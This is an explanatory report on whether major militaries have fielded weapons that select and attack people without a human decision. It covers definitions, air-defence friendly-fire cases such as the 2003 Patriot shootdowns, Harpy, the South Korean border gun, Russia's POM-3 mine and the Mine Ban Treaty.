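# Weapons that select and attack people without a human decision: what major militaries have fielded, and what has held them back

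## What it means for a weapon to select and attack people on its own

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Selecting a target means picking out a particular object or person for attack, and engaging it means applying force to it. Militaries have openly used such weapons against missiles, aircraft and radars for decades. Evidence up to November 2026 suggests that, apart from landmines, no major military has openly fielded one for use against people.

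The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the laws of war, found in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that militaries generally use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and that human operators who can intervene supervise almost all of these weapons. In a working paper of August 2026, the ICRC (2026) still used the words "if developed" when referring to autonomous weapons for use against people. Investigators, journalists and people in the arms industry have reported attacks by such weapons on people in Libya and Ukraine, but these reports are weaker evidence than a government's statement that its forces have such a weapon.

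It is less clear how firmly anything holds militaries back. No treaty bans these weapons by name. American policy does not prohibit them either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. Senior US officials have not confirmed that the country has or is developing any, but have said that rivals might compel it to develop them. These weapons appeal to militaries mainly because they need no operator and so can keep working after the enemy has cut their communications.

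### One attack, step by step

Suppose a soldier sends a small drone carrying a camera and an explosive charge toward a line of enemy trenches. At launch, the soldier sets where it may fly and for how long. The drone then flies back and forth, searching the ground. Its sensors detect something warm that moves, and its software compares the signal with a target profile, a general description of what the drone may attack, such as a shape, heat signature or speed. Selection is the point at which one particular figure on the camera becomes the target. The drone then dives at the target, but if its design requires approval, a person must first approve that specific attack.

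Military writers sort weapons by the person's role in this sequence. A person "in the loop" must approve each attack. A person "on the loop" can watch an attack and stop it. A person "out of the loop" can neither approve nor stop an attack once the weapon is on its way.

| Step | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Person | Person | Person |
| Search | Person or software | Software | Software |
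| Detection | Person or software | Software | Software |
| Selection | Person, sometimes from the software's suggestions | Software | Software |
| Approval | Person must say yes | None needed, but a person can stop the attack | None, and nobody can stop the attack |
| Strike | Person or software | Software | Software |

A person always launches the weapon, so an attack "without a human decision" means one without a human decision about the specific target. The ICRC stresses that a human always decides to carry out the attack and stays accountable for it, but that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know who or what will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

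Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, an AI-equipped drone in use in Ukraine. A person is still in the loop because they select the target, but the drone can complete the rest of the attack on its own, including the final strike. Engineers call this terminal guidance, which means that software steers the drone through the last part of its flight to the chosen target.

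The labels also obscure differences in how much the person actually does. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, told a British parliamentary committee that control over a weapon is meaningful only if the operator has time to override the machine. His *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems* also warns of automation bias, the tendency to overrate what a computer proposes. Human control is only nominal when an operator on the loop has half a second to veto a strike, or when one in the loop approves every suggestion unread. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out that the three positions have no settled legal force, and that the actual degree of control depends on the weapon's design, how a unit deploys it and whether anyone can intervene in time.

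### Three definitions and one drone

The most widely quoted definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense. Under its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if it needs nothing more from an operator, after someone has switched it on, to select targets and engage them. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A specific target group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. A missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has chosen is therefore semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance.

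The ICRC's definition uses nearly the same words but emphasises what triggers the strike. It counts a weapon as autonomous if sensors set off the attack because something in the surroundings matches a generalised target profile. The weapon need not contain artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts even mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, while the American directive excludes them.

Britain long used a far narrower definition. In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), the UK Ministry of Defence called a system "autonomous" only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. It called a system "automated" if it followed predefined rules in response to its sensors, so that anyone who knew the rules could predict its output. The ministry added that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and probably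 would not for many years, if ever.

Whether Harpy, a drone made by the Israeli company IAI, counts as a weapon that selects and attacks people on its own depends on how the definition is worded. According to Enemark, once activated, it surveys a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source and explodes. It needs no link to an operator, though its design limits how long and how far it can fly.

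A crew that sends Harpy to hunt for any enemy radar in a region has chosen a type of target but not a specific one, so the drone is autonomous under the American directive. If the crew instead knows of a single radar and times the launch so that only that radar is likely to be within range when the seeker switches on, the same drone could count as semi-autonomous, because the directive classes homing munitions used this way as semi-autonomous. The ICRC's definition has no such clause about tactics. In both cases, a signal that fits a general profile triggers the strike, so Harpy would probably count as autonomous in both. Under the old British test, Harpy was never autonomous, because it applies a fixed rule and does not understand intent, so Britain could have bought it and still truthfully denied having autonomous weapons.

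In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the same committee, Tom Watts objected that the British definition set a technical bar that might be unattainable and departed from the definitions of many other states. The campaign group Article 36 had already noted in *Shifting definitions* (2018) that the UK Ministry of Defence was becoming more flexible, and thought the likely reason was pressure from members of parliament and civil society. The ministry's page for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* now lists the doctrine as withdrawn.

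Countries had no common description of these weapons until September 2026, when 128 of them agreed on a text at United Nations talks in Geneva, as The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the person operating them. The chair of the talks put two understandings on record in a session that the United Nations transcribed. First, a system is judged by what it is capable of, whatever purpose its designers had in mind. Second, a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the attackers themselves have determined, such as a formation they have identified, so a weapon that selects its own targets within a category is still autonomous. The first understanding goes further than the American directive, whose category of semi-autonomous weapons depends partly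 on how the military intends a weapon to work. The second closely matches the directive.

### People and objects

None of these definitions depends on whether the target is a person. The laws of war are the main source of the distinction between anti-personnel weapons, which are for use against people, and anti-materiel weapons, which are for use against objects such as missiles, drones, radars and vehicles.

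Three rules of those laws matter most. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians or at fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires constant care, which includes verifying targets, choosing means that spare civilians where feasible, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. These duties bind people, so a person who lets a machine select targets must fulfil them in advance. In the ICRC's reading, the user must be satisfied when activating the weapon that every strike it might make, over its whole area and period of operation, will be lawful.

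That demand is manageable for some objects. A tank or a warship is a military objective by its nature and will still be one an hour later. A weapon that listens for the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to sink a merchant ship by mistake. The ICRC contrasts such cases with a weapon set to attack utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, which could also hit fleeing civilians in trucks of the same shape.

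The difficulty is much greater with people, because a person can gain or lose protection within seconds. A soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look to a sensor like one raising a rifle to fire. A wounded soldier may lie still, thrash about or crawl toward the enemy for help. Even states disagree about what a white flag means. France and Belgium treat it as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as an offer to negotiate. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy is a lawful target while doing so, but one who steals them to sell is not, and the two look identical from the air. The ICRC finds it difficult to picture realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

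The US government, by contrast, argued in a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service that automated target selection and engagement can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less collateral damage. This is a serious reply to worries about bystanders. It is a weaker reply to worries about soldiers who raise their hands to surrender, because greater accuracy would not stop a weapon from attacking them.

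Older weapons law makes the same distinction between people and things. States have banned lasers designed to blind people and restricted the use of exploding bullets against them, but lasers and explosive shells remain lawful for use against equipment.

Anti-materiel weapons can also kill people. A drone that selects a tank will probably kill the crew, though no person will have selected them. It is still an anti-materiel weapon because its target profile describes a vehicle, and the ICRC lists tanks, armoured personnel carriers and fighter jets among the objects that are military by nature. The legal reasoning is that a tank's status as a military object is stable and that the people inside share its danger. But the drone cannot tell when a crew still inside the tank has decided to surrender, just as it could not tell that an infantryman was surrendering. People near a target are also at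 risk. Enemark notes that Harpy, which attacks only radars, apparently cannot abort its dive if someone walks up to the antenna.

### A ladder of evidence

Claims about autonomous weapons vary widely in how much they prove, and people use the word "autonomous" inconsistently. In its 2017 doctrine, the British military warned officers that manufacturers often call a product autonomous when the military would call it automated. It helps to rank the weapons by strength of proof, from weakest to strongest.

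An advertisement is the weakest evidence that a weapon can select and attack people on its own, because it shows only what a company hopes to sell. A test is stronger evidence, since it shows that the function works at least under the conditions of the trial.

The next category is weapons reportedly used, meaning that journalists, investigators or soldiers have described an attack in war that the responsible military has not confirmed. Wreckage can make such a report quite strong. According to Outlook India, after a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, investigators recovered an Nvidia computer and software that appeared to have picked the target by sight. The apparent target was a set of propane tanks, so even in this case the drone would have been attacking an object rather than the people it killed.

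The next rung up is for weapons fielded with their automatic mode unused. These weapons could select targets themselves, but the units that have them are under orders to have a person approve each attack. Such a weapon is autonomous under the description agreed in Geneva because it has the capability, though its owner can truthfully say that humans make every decision. The top rung is for weapons that are both fielded and acknowledged. The US directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments, and acknowledgement has to come from the government or military concerned. The ladder ranks weapons by proof rather than harm, so a drone on the "reportedly used" rung may have killed people while a higher-ranked weapon with an unused automatic mode has killed nobody.

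### How scholars recognise a taboo

If no major military has fielded a weapon that selects and attacks people on its own, one possible reason is a taboo, a norm so strong that breaking it brings shame. Two political scientists have done the most to show how one might tell whether a taboo is the reason.

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price argues that violations do not by themselves disprove a taboo, because what the violator does afterwards matters as much. Italy tried to hide its use of mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, then excused it as a reprisal for atrocities. Iraq spent years denying that it had gassed Iranian troops. Governments that conceal or deny a violation, or plead special circumstances, act as if others will hold them to the rule.

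In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald studied why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Disuse alone doesn't show that a taboo exists, since fear of retaliation could also explain it. She therefore looked at wars in which the United States fought opponents without nuclear weapons, including Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, and searched the record of what American leaders told one another. For her, the taboo is the belief that using nuclear weapons would be wrong, and disuse is only a sign of that belief. Some of her best evidence comes from men who resented it. In 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed.

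A military may also decide not to use a weapon because it misidentifies too many targets or because a human pilot still does the job better. This kind of restraint ends when the engineering improves or the need grows. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Transformer reports that he has also said such weapons may prove critical to national defence. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas in relying on AI, but also says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems".

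Armies hide new weapons for ordinary reasons, such as keeping the enemy from preparing countermeasures, so their silence about a weapon is weak evidence that they are ashamed of it. A government's response to an accusation is better evidence. It may deny the attack, excuse it as an exception, or defend the weapon as legitimate and order more.

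## Air-defence systems, anti-radar munitions and border guns

The oldest autonomous weapons still in regular service, mines aside, protect ships and bases from missiles that arrive too fast for people to respond. In April 2026 ARI, an American AI policy group, listed the Phalanx gun, the Aegis and Patriot missile systems and Harpy-type munitions among the weapons that the United States and other countries have fielded for decades. All are for use against objects. The nearest to an anti-personnel version is a South Korean machine gun used to monitor the border with North Korea, but its maker has denied that it can fire by itself.

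### Phalanx and Aegis

In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with missiles that flew low over the water, and navies began to worry that their gunners could not react in time. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, traces the American Phalanx to that worry. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. It entered service around 1980, and by 2017 its makers had built more than 850 for over twenty countries.

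These air-defence systems follow roughly the same sequence in automatic mode. Before switching the system to automatic, people define the zones in which it may fire, using the known flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and program the rules for ranking threats. When the radar detects an object, the computer works out its speed and course and checks them against the zones and rules. Some systems also send out a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. If several objects qualify, the computer chooses which to attack first. It then fires unless the crew, who are on the loop, stop it.

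Crews have very little time to stop an attack. Bode and Watts put the interval between detection and firing at around six seconds for several short-range systems, including the Goalkeeper gun and Russia's Pantsir. That is long enough to press a button but hardly long enough to discover that the computer has made a mistake. Phalanx does the same job at similarly close range, so its crew probably has no longer.

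Aegis, which works on a larger scale, links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and its radar can reportedly track more than a hundred targets at once. Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate Autonomy* explains that Aegis, like Patriot, has a fully autonomous mode because a salvo of missiles can overwhelm human operators. ARI stresses that the software in these older systems consists of fixed if-then rules. The rules check whether a radar track meets conditions that people wrote years earlier. The same input always produces the same output, and engineers can work out afterwards why the system fired.

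In the worst Aegis disaster, people made the decision to fire. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software and military accidents, recounts that Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending toward them like an attacking jet. The decision to fire came four minutes after the airliner appeared on the radar screen.

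The display gave the plane's altitude but not how fast it was changing, so sailors had to compare readings taken at different times and do the arithmetic during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator showing the rate of change. The computer may also have reassigned the airliner's track number to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier elsewhere, in which case crew members who asked about the old number got the wrong aircraft's data. Having a person make the decision did not protect the passengers, because that person was mistaken about what the ship was about to shoot.

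### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system, and 18 countries operate it, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. The fullest insider's account of its automation is *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with the system for more than 35 years. Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

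Patriot's engineers took the logic for its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system built to stop Soviet nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley's early studies found the automatic mode's rules too "brittle" for that setting, unable to reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because crews needed automatic mode to intercept Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Army left the war confident in Patriot, then cut training and staffed it with less experienced crews.

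Late on 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their equipment queried the aircraft and got no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

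The British board of inquiry found many contributing failures. Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by a broad profile based on the types in use worldwide, though only Iraq's mattered. The Tornado fitted that profile as it descended. The jet's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and saw little of the wider air picture. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated, not that it fired automatically.

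The board also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the battery's crew had waited. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. American investigators found no negligence (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). According to Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the battery was in a mode that required human approval for each engagement, and the operator accepted the computer's wrong identification and approved the attack that killed the Tornado's crew.

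The second shootdown followed from a precaution taken after the first. Hawley reports that commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the supposed missile, found nothing there, and hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

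According to US Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre instead mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the others seem more credible, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Both versions may describe the same order, since readying the launchers amounted to firing them. But in Central Command's version people chose to attack on bad information, while in Hawley's nobody chose to attack. Hawley's is somewhat more convincing, because he led the Army laboratory's later work on the shootdowns and because a false track explains how operators could confuse a plane with a much faster missile, which the official summary did not explain.

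The accounts also conflict on blame. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, on the grounds that he could have aborted the attack after launch. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought a reprimand would have been unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do.

Patriot had performed well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. The two friendly jets bring the total to the 11 engagements that Hawley uses, so nearly one in five was against friendly aircraft. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. In the third, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked onto the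 plane, but nobody was hurt.

The board explained that the Army had set up Patriot for heavy missile attacks, which it did not face in this war. The system's "largely automatic" procedures suited such attacks, but coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during those 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With around 60 batteries watching them, there may have been millions of chances to misidentify a friendly plane, and even a tiny error rate could be fatal. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

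After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The Army later added checks before launch and taught crews to question the computer's identifications. Hawley still considered their training too short in 2017, and reported that similar errors kept occurring in tests whenever events didn't follow the script.

### Harpy, which goes looking for its target

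Unlike an air-defence battery, which waits for targets to come within range, the Israeli drone Harpy flies out to find air-defence radars. It searches an area chosen by its crew for the signals these radars transmit, and once it detects the right kind of signal, it attacks without further orders.

An ordinary anti-radiation missile also homes in on a radar signal, but a pilot usually fires it at a radar that someone has already located. A Harpy crew may launch without knowing whether the area contains any radar. Nobody can veto the strike after launch, whereas a Phalanx crew has a brief chance to do so. People control Harpy only by choosing the area, the timing and the kind of signal beforehand. Bode and Watts cite a classification that calls guns like Phalanx "first-wave" autonomous weapons and places Harpy in the second wave.

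Harpy shows that countries will accept a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a human decision, at least when those targets are distinctive enough. It searches for the recognisable signal that an air-defence radar transmits. Because people do not emit such a signal, Harpy cannot mistake a civilian walking down a road for a target, as a weapon searching for body heat could.

### The South Korean border gun

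The SGR-A1 is a stationary gun designed to detect people. South Korea began funding it in 2003 to take over guard duty along the Demilitarized Zone, the strip about 250 kilometres long between it and North Korea. Samsung Techwin, now Hanwha Aerospace, developed the gun with Korea University and had prototypes by 2006. It is about chest-high and can carry a light machine gun or a grenade launcher. It has a thermal camera, an infrared lamp for night vision, a laser rangefinder, and separate cameras for surveillance, tracking and zoom. It can detect a target up to four kilometres away by day and up to about two at night.

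The system treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy. When it detects someone, it requests an access code and checks the answer by voice recognition. If the person does not give the right code in time, the possible responses are an alarm, rubber bullets or live fire. An operator can override the gun and talk to the person through its microphone and loudspeaker.

Sources disagree on whether the gun can fire without an operator. A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University described firing by a soldier or by the robot in "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". The BBC, NBC and The Atlantic also described the gun as autonomous. In 2010 a Samsung Techwin spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, told Popular Science that the robots could carry out surveillance automatically but "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". An official at the South Korean defence ministry,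 Shin Hyun-don, had described the goal as turning soldiers' guard and observation work over to a robot system, which doesn't specify who would decide to fire.

Both sides could be partly right. The developers may have built an automatic mode into the prototype and then removed or locked it, or the academics may have mistaken a planned feature for a working one. Samsung's denial does not settle the question, because a company might deny having such a weapon either because its product could not do it or because it thought the weapon shameful. Stars and Stripes, the US military's newspaper, reported in 2010 that robots with machine guns were deployed in the zone, but the project is classified and the number is unknown. The gun was therefore reportedly deployed and may have had an automatic mode, but this evidence does not show that South Korea has acknowledged fielding a weapon that selects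 and attacks people on its own.

If the gun does have such a mode, the zone is an unusually favourable place to use it, because it is heavily guarded and almost nobody has an innocent reason to be there. But North Korean soldiers have crossed it to defect. A defector looks much like a raider on a thermal camera, and would probably not know the access code.

Israel has similar guns on its border with Gaza, known as Sentry Tech, but they work by remote control. Sensors may alert a soldier in an operations room to someone near the fence, but the soldier watches the camera picture, picks the target and fires, so these are not autonomous weapons. The guns depend on their connection to the operations room. In the attack of 7 October 2023, Hamas used drones against communications and observation towers along the border and against some of the guns. Software that let the guns fire after losing contact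 with the operations room would remove part of that weakness, but drones could still destroy the guns.

### Has air defence lowered the standard?

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in 2018 that norms about autonomous weapons can grow out of practice as well as formal debate, because what militaries routinely do comes to seem appropriate, at least to them. Bode's later study with Watts applies this idea to air defence. As engineers automated more tasks, operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising it. They are now supposed to catch the computer's errors within seconds, often without knowing how it produced its results. At least 89 militaries operate air-defence systems, and Bode and Watts argue that their practices have quietly set a low standard for human control. They think this undermines efforts to create a treaty requiring "meaningful human control", which means that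 humans must have real understanding of, and influence over, each use of force.

In 2014 Lord Astor, answering for the Ministry of Defence, told Parliament that a human authorised every release of weapons in British operations. He named Phalanx as one of the few systems that acquire their own targets, but said that a human had to authorise these to fire too. For a gun in automatic mode, that authorisation may be no more than the decision to switch it on. If so, a minister could describe an autonomous weapon in use as being under full human authority, and no one had to defend this change in what the phrase meant.

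The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it has defended such air-defence systems. Bode and Watts quote a 2020 publication in which it reasoned that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to be under meaningful human control because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions rather than people and allow a human override. The argument is a good one for a ship's gun firing at a fast, low missile over open water. It is also awkward for the campaign, because Bode and Watts can cite it as a sign of how far even opponents of autonomous weapons have come to accept that a person may have only a few seconds to veto an attack.

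The argument does not extend to Patriot. Hawley called its surroundings "cluttered and ambiguous", and the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles in 2003 supports that description. Skies over the sea can be crowded too. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in what Central Command called an apparent case of friendly fire, according to Fabey, in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both aviators ejected safely. The case is evidence of crowded skies but not of a failed automatic mode, because it is not publicly known whether automation played a part. The campaign's other defence of these systems is that they target objects. That is true of their intended targets, but Patriot missiles also killed three airmen.

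Bode and Watts have good evidence that supervision is often weaker than it sounds, but their claim about a spreading norm is harder to establish. They chose their detailed cases from disasters, which show how control fails but not how often it works. The restrictions on Patriot after 2003 also raised the standard for a time. They reply that such changes were tactical and that no military reconsidered the general trend toward automation. That seems fair for air defence, especially now that armies want automatic guns to stop drones as well as missiles.

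There is less evidence that the lower standard has spread to weapons aimed at people. The American directive exempts supervised defensive weapons from its special senior review only if they target objects. Phalanx's makers openly sell it as a gun that fires at missiles by itself, but when Samsung Techwin was asked about a gun that watches for people, the company said the gun could not fire by itself.

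## Anti-personnel mines and the treaty against them

Governments have been far more open about anti-personnel mines than Samsung Techwin was about its border gun. Russia told the United Nations in 2020 that it sees them as an effective way to secure its borders, and Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million. A mine explodes when someone sets it off, without anyone deciding at that moment to attack that person. If mines count as autonomous weapons, major militaries have openly fielded such weapons against people for generations.

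Mines also provide rare evidence of how a ban on such weapons holds up over time. Most countries gave up mines after 1997, but a few are now readopting them.

### Does a mine select its target?

The ICRC (2021) counts a weapon as autonomous if no person chooses the specific target. A soldier who buries a mine with a pressure plate doesn't know who will step on it or when, so the mine is autonomous by this definition. The same explosive would not be autonomous if the soldier watched the road and set it off by remote control.

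The ICRC also points to mines when answering critics who see too little humanitarian harm from autonomous weapons to justify new rules. It argues in *Autonomous weapons* (2021) that the harm from "victim-activated weapons" is already well documented, and that autonomous weapons raise the same underlying problem.

The case against counting mines as weapons that select their targets is that a pressure plate does not search for anyone or classify what it finds. Selecting a target seems to require some ability to pass over things that are not targets, but anything heavy enough sets off a mine, whether it is a child or a soldier. A mine also stays where it is, so the army that laid it can fence off the area and post warnings, whereas a drone flies to its victims. But a mine can kill decades after the war, while a drone soon runs out of power.

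Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, but that is weak evidence about whether they count as autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense gives no reason for the exclusion in the directive, and the United States has had a separate landmine policy.

Whether an ordinary mine counts as a weapon that selects and attacks people without a human decision therefore depends on what "select" means. Under the ICRC's definition, it does count. But the use of mines triggered by pressure plates is weak evidence of whether militaries would accept a weapon that searches for people and identifies which of them fit a profile. A newer Russian mine can do part of this.

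### The POM-3, which listens for footsteps

The POM-3 is a scatterable mine that Russia unveiled in 2015. A rocket carries it to the area, a parachute brings it down upright, and on landing it pushes a seismic sensor into the soil. According to F. and Jenzen-Jones, in *Russian POM-3 anti-personnel landmines documented in Ukraine (2022)*, the mine compares vibrations with a stored catalogue of seismic signatures. If the vibrations resemble human footsteps closely enough and are growing stronger, which suggests that someone is approaching, a small charge throws the warhead into the air. It explodes at roughly chest height and sends out about 1,850 fragments. Estimates of the range at which it can kill or injure run from 8 to 16 metres.

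Apart from the search, this is the sequence of an autonomous attack, with a target profile that describes a walking human being.

Some accounts go further and claim that the mine uses artificial intelligence to recognise friendly soldiers. F. and Jenzen-Jones found no independent support for this, and they considered it implausible that the mine could tell soldiers from civilians, given what is known of its sensors. A farmer's footsteps are probably much like an infantryman's. The mine can disarm or destroy itself after a set period, which limits how long it endangers people but not whom it attacks.

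There is good evidence that Russia has used the POM-3. On 28 March 2022, Ukrainian bomb-disposal technicians in the Kharkiv region found POM-3s that had failed to deploy (Human Rights Watch, 2022). Markings dated the canister to 2021, and Ukraine has neither the mine nor its launcher. Video also shows two launch vehicles firing full salvos of 50 rockets, and each salvo can carry an estimated 600 mines. The photographs do not show whether the mines that did deploy hit anyone.

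Russia has fielded the POM-3 openly. Deliveries to its military began in 2019, the year the mine's makers displayed it at an arms exhibition, and the launcher appeared in a Moscow parade in 2020. The POM-3 is therefore the hardest case for the claim that no major military has openly fielded an autonomous weapon against people. The claim holds only if mines are excluded as a category or if an autonomous weapon must search for its targets. The second condition has some merit, because a weapon that moves can reach people who have stayed away from the battlefield. But the POM-3 shows that at least one major power is willing to field a weapon that uses a sensor and a stored profile to determine when to kill a person.

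### How the ban took hold

Governments tried to regulate mines before most of them agreed to a ban. In 1907 they required certain naval mines to become harmless once the user lost control of them. In 1980 they restricted land mines through a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the United Nations treaty under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. States soon judged the protocol inadequate, and in 1996 they added rules on fencing, monitoring and how long some mines could stay active.

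By then the International Campaign to Ban Landmines was pressing for a complete ban. Six organisations, among them Human Rights Watch and a group of American Vietnam veterans, had founded it in 1992. These organisations had seen mines maim people and keep farmers off their land in the countries where they worked. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, led negotiations outside the United Nations, and 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the German military's university in Munich, told Defense One (2021) that the ICRC's position also greatly affected the outcome.

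The treaty prohibits members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear the mines from their land. The treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines.

Most members have kept their commitments. Ninety-four have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and 32 have cleared all known contamination, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Use by governments has become rare. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) identified new use by the forces of Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia and Ukraine.

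Casualties are a rougher measure, because the totals include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs, often from old wars. The ICRC credits the treaty with a vast decrease in mine victims. The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* reports that the yearly total fell from 7,093 in 2020 to about 4,700 in 2022, then rose to 6,929 in 2025. At least 84 percent of the casualties in 2025 were civilians. Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, had the most casualties. Syria's total rose by more than half as refugees returned to contaminated land, so part of the increase came from mines and munitions left over from earlier fighting.

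The treaty also seems to have influenced some countries that never joined, though it is hard to separate its effect from policies they already had. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, before the treaty existed. In 2022 the Biden administration committed not to help anyone do what the treaty forbids, except in connection with the Korean Peninsula. Every year the UN General Assembly votes on a resolution supporting the treaty, and until 2023 no country had voted against it. Even Russia said in 2020 that it shared the treaty's goals.

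Richard Price's test for a taboo, which looks at how violators behave afterwards, gives a similar result in a recent case. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their disputed border, where several Thai soldiers had been injured. Both countries are parties to the treaty. Cambodia denied the accusation and did not claim a right to lay mines.

### The withdrawals, Ukraine and the United States

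In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said security in their region had "fundamentally deteriorated", the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and their forces needed freedom to choose new weapons. Finland followed in April. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted more versatile ways to prepare for changes. The Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, called the five withdrawals the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

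Military leaders in some of these countries had recently seen no need to leave the treaty. In January 2024 the head of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that far more efficient weapons existed and that mines did little against mechanised infantry. Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could meet its military objectives while staying in the treaty. The Finnish military had said in 2022 that it did not consider the mines a critical capability.

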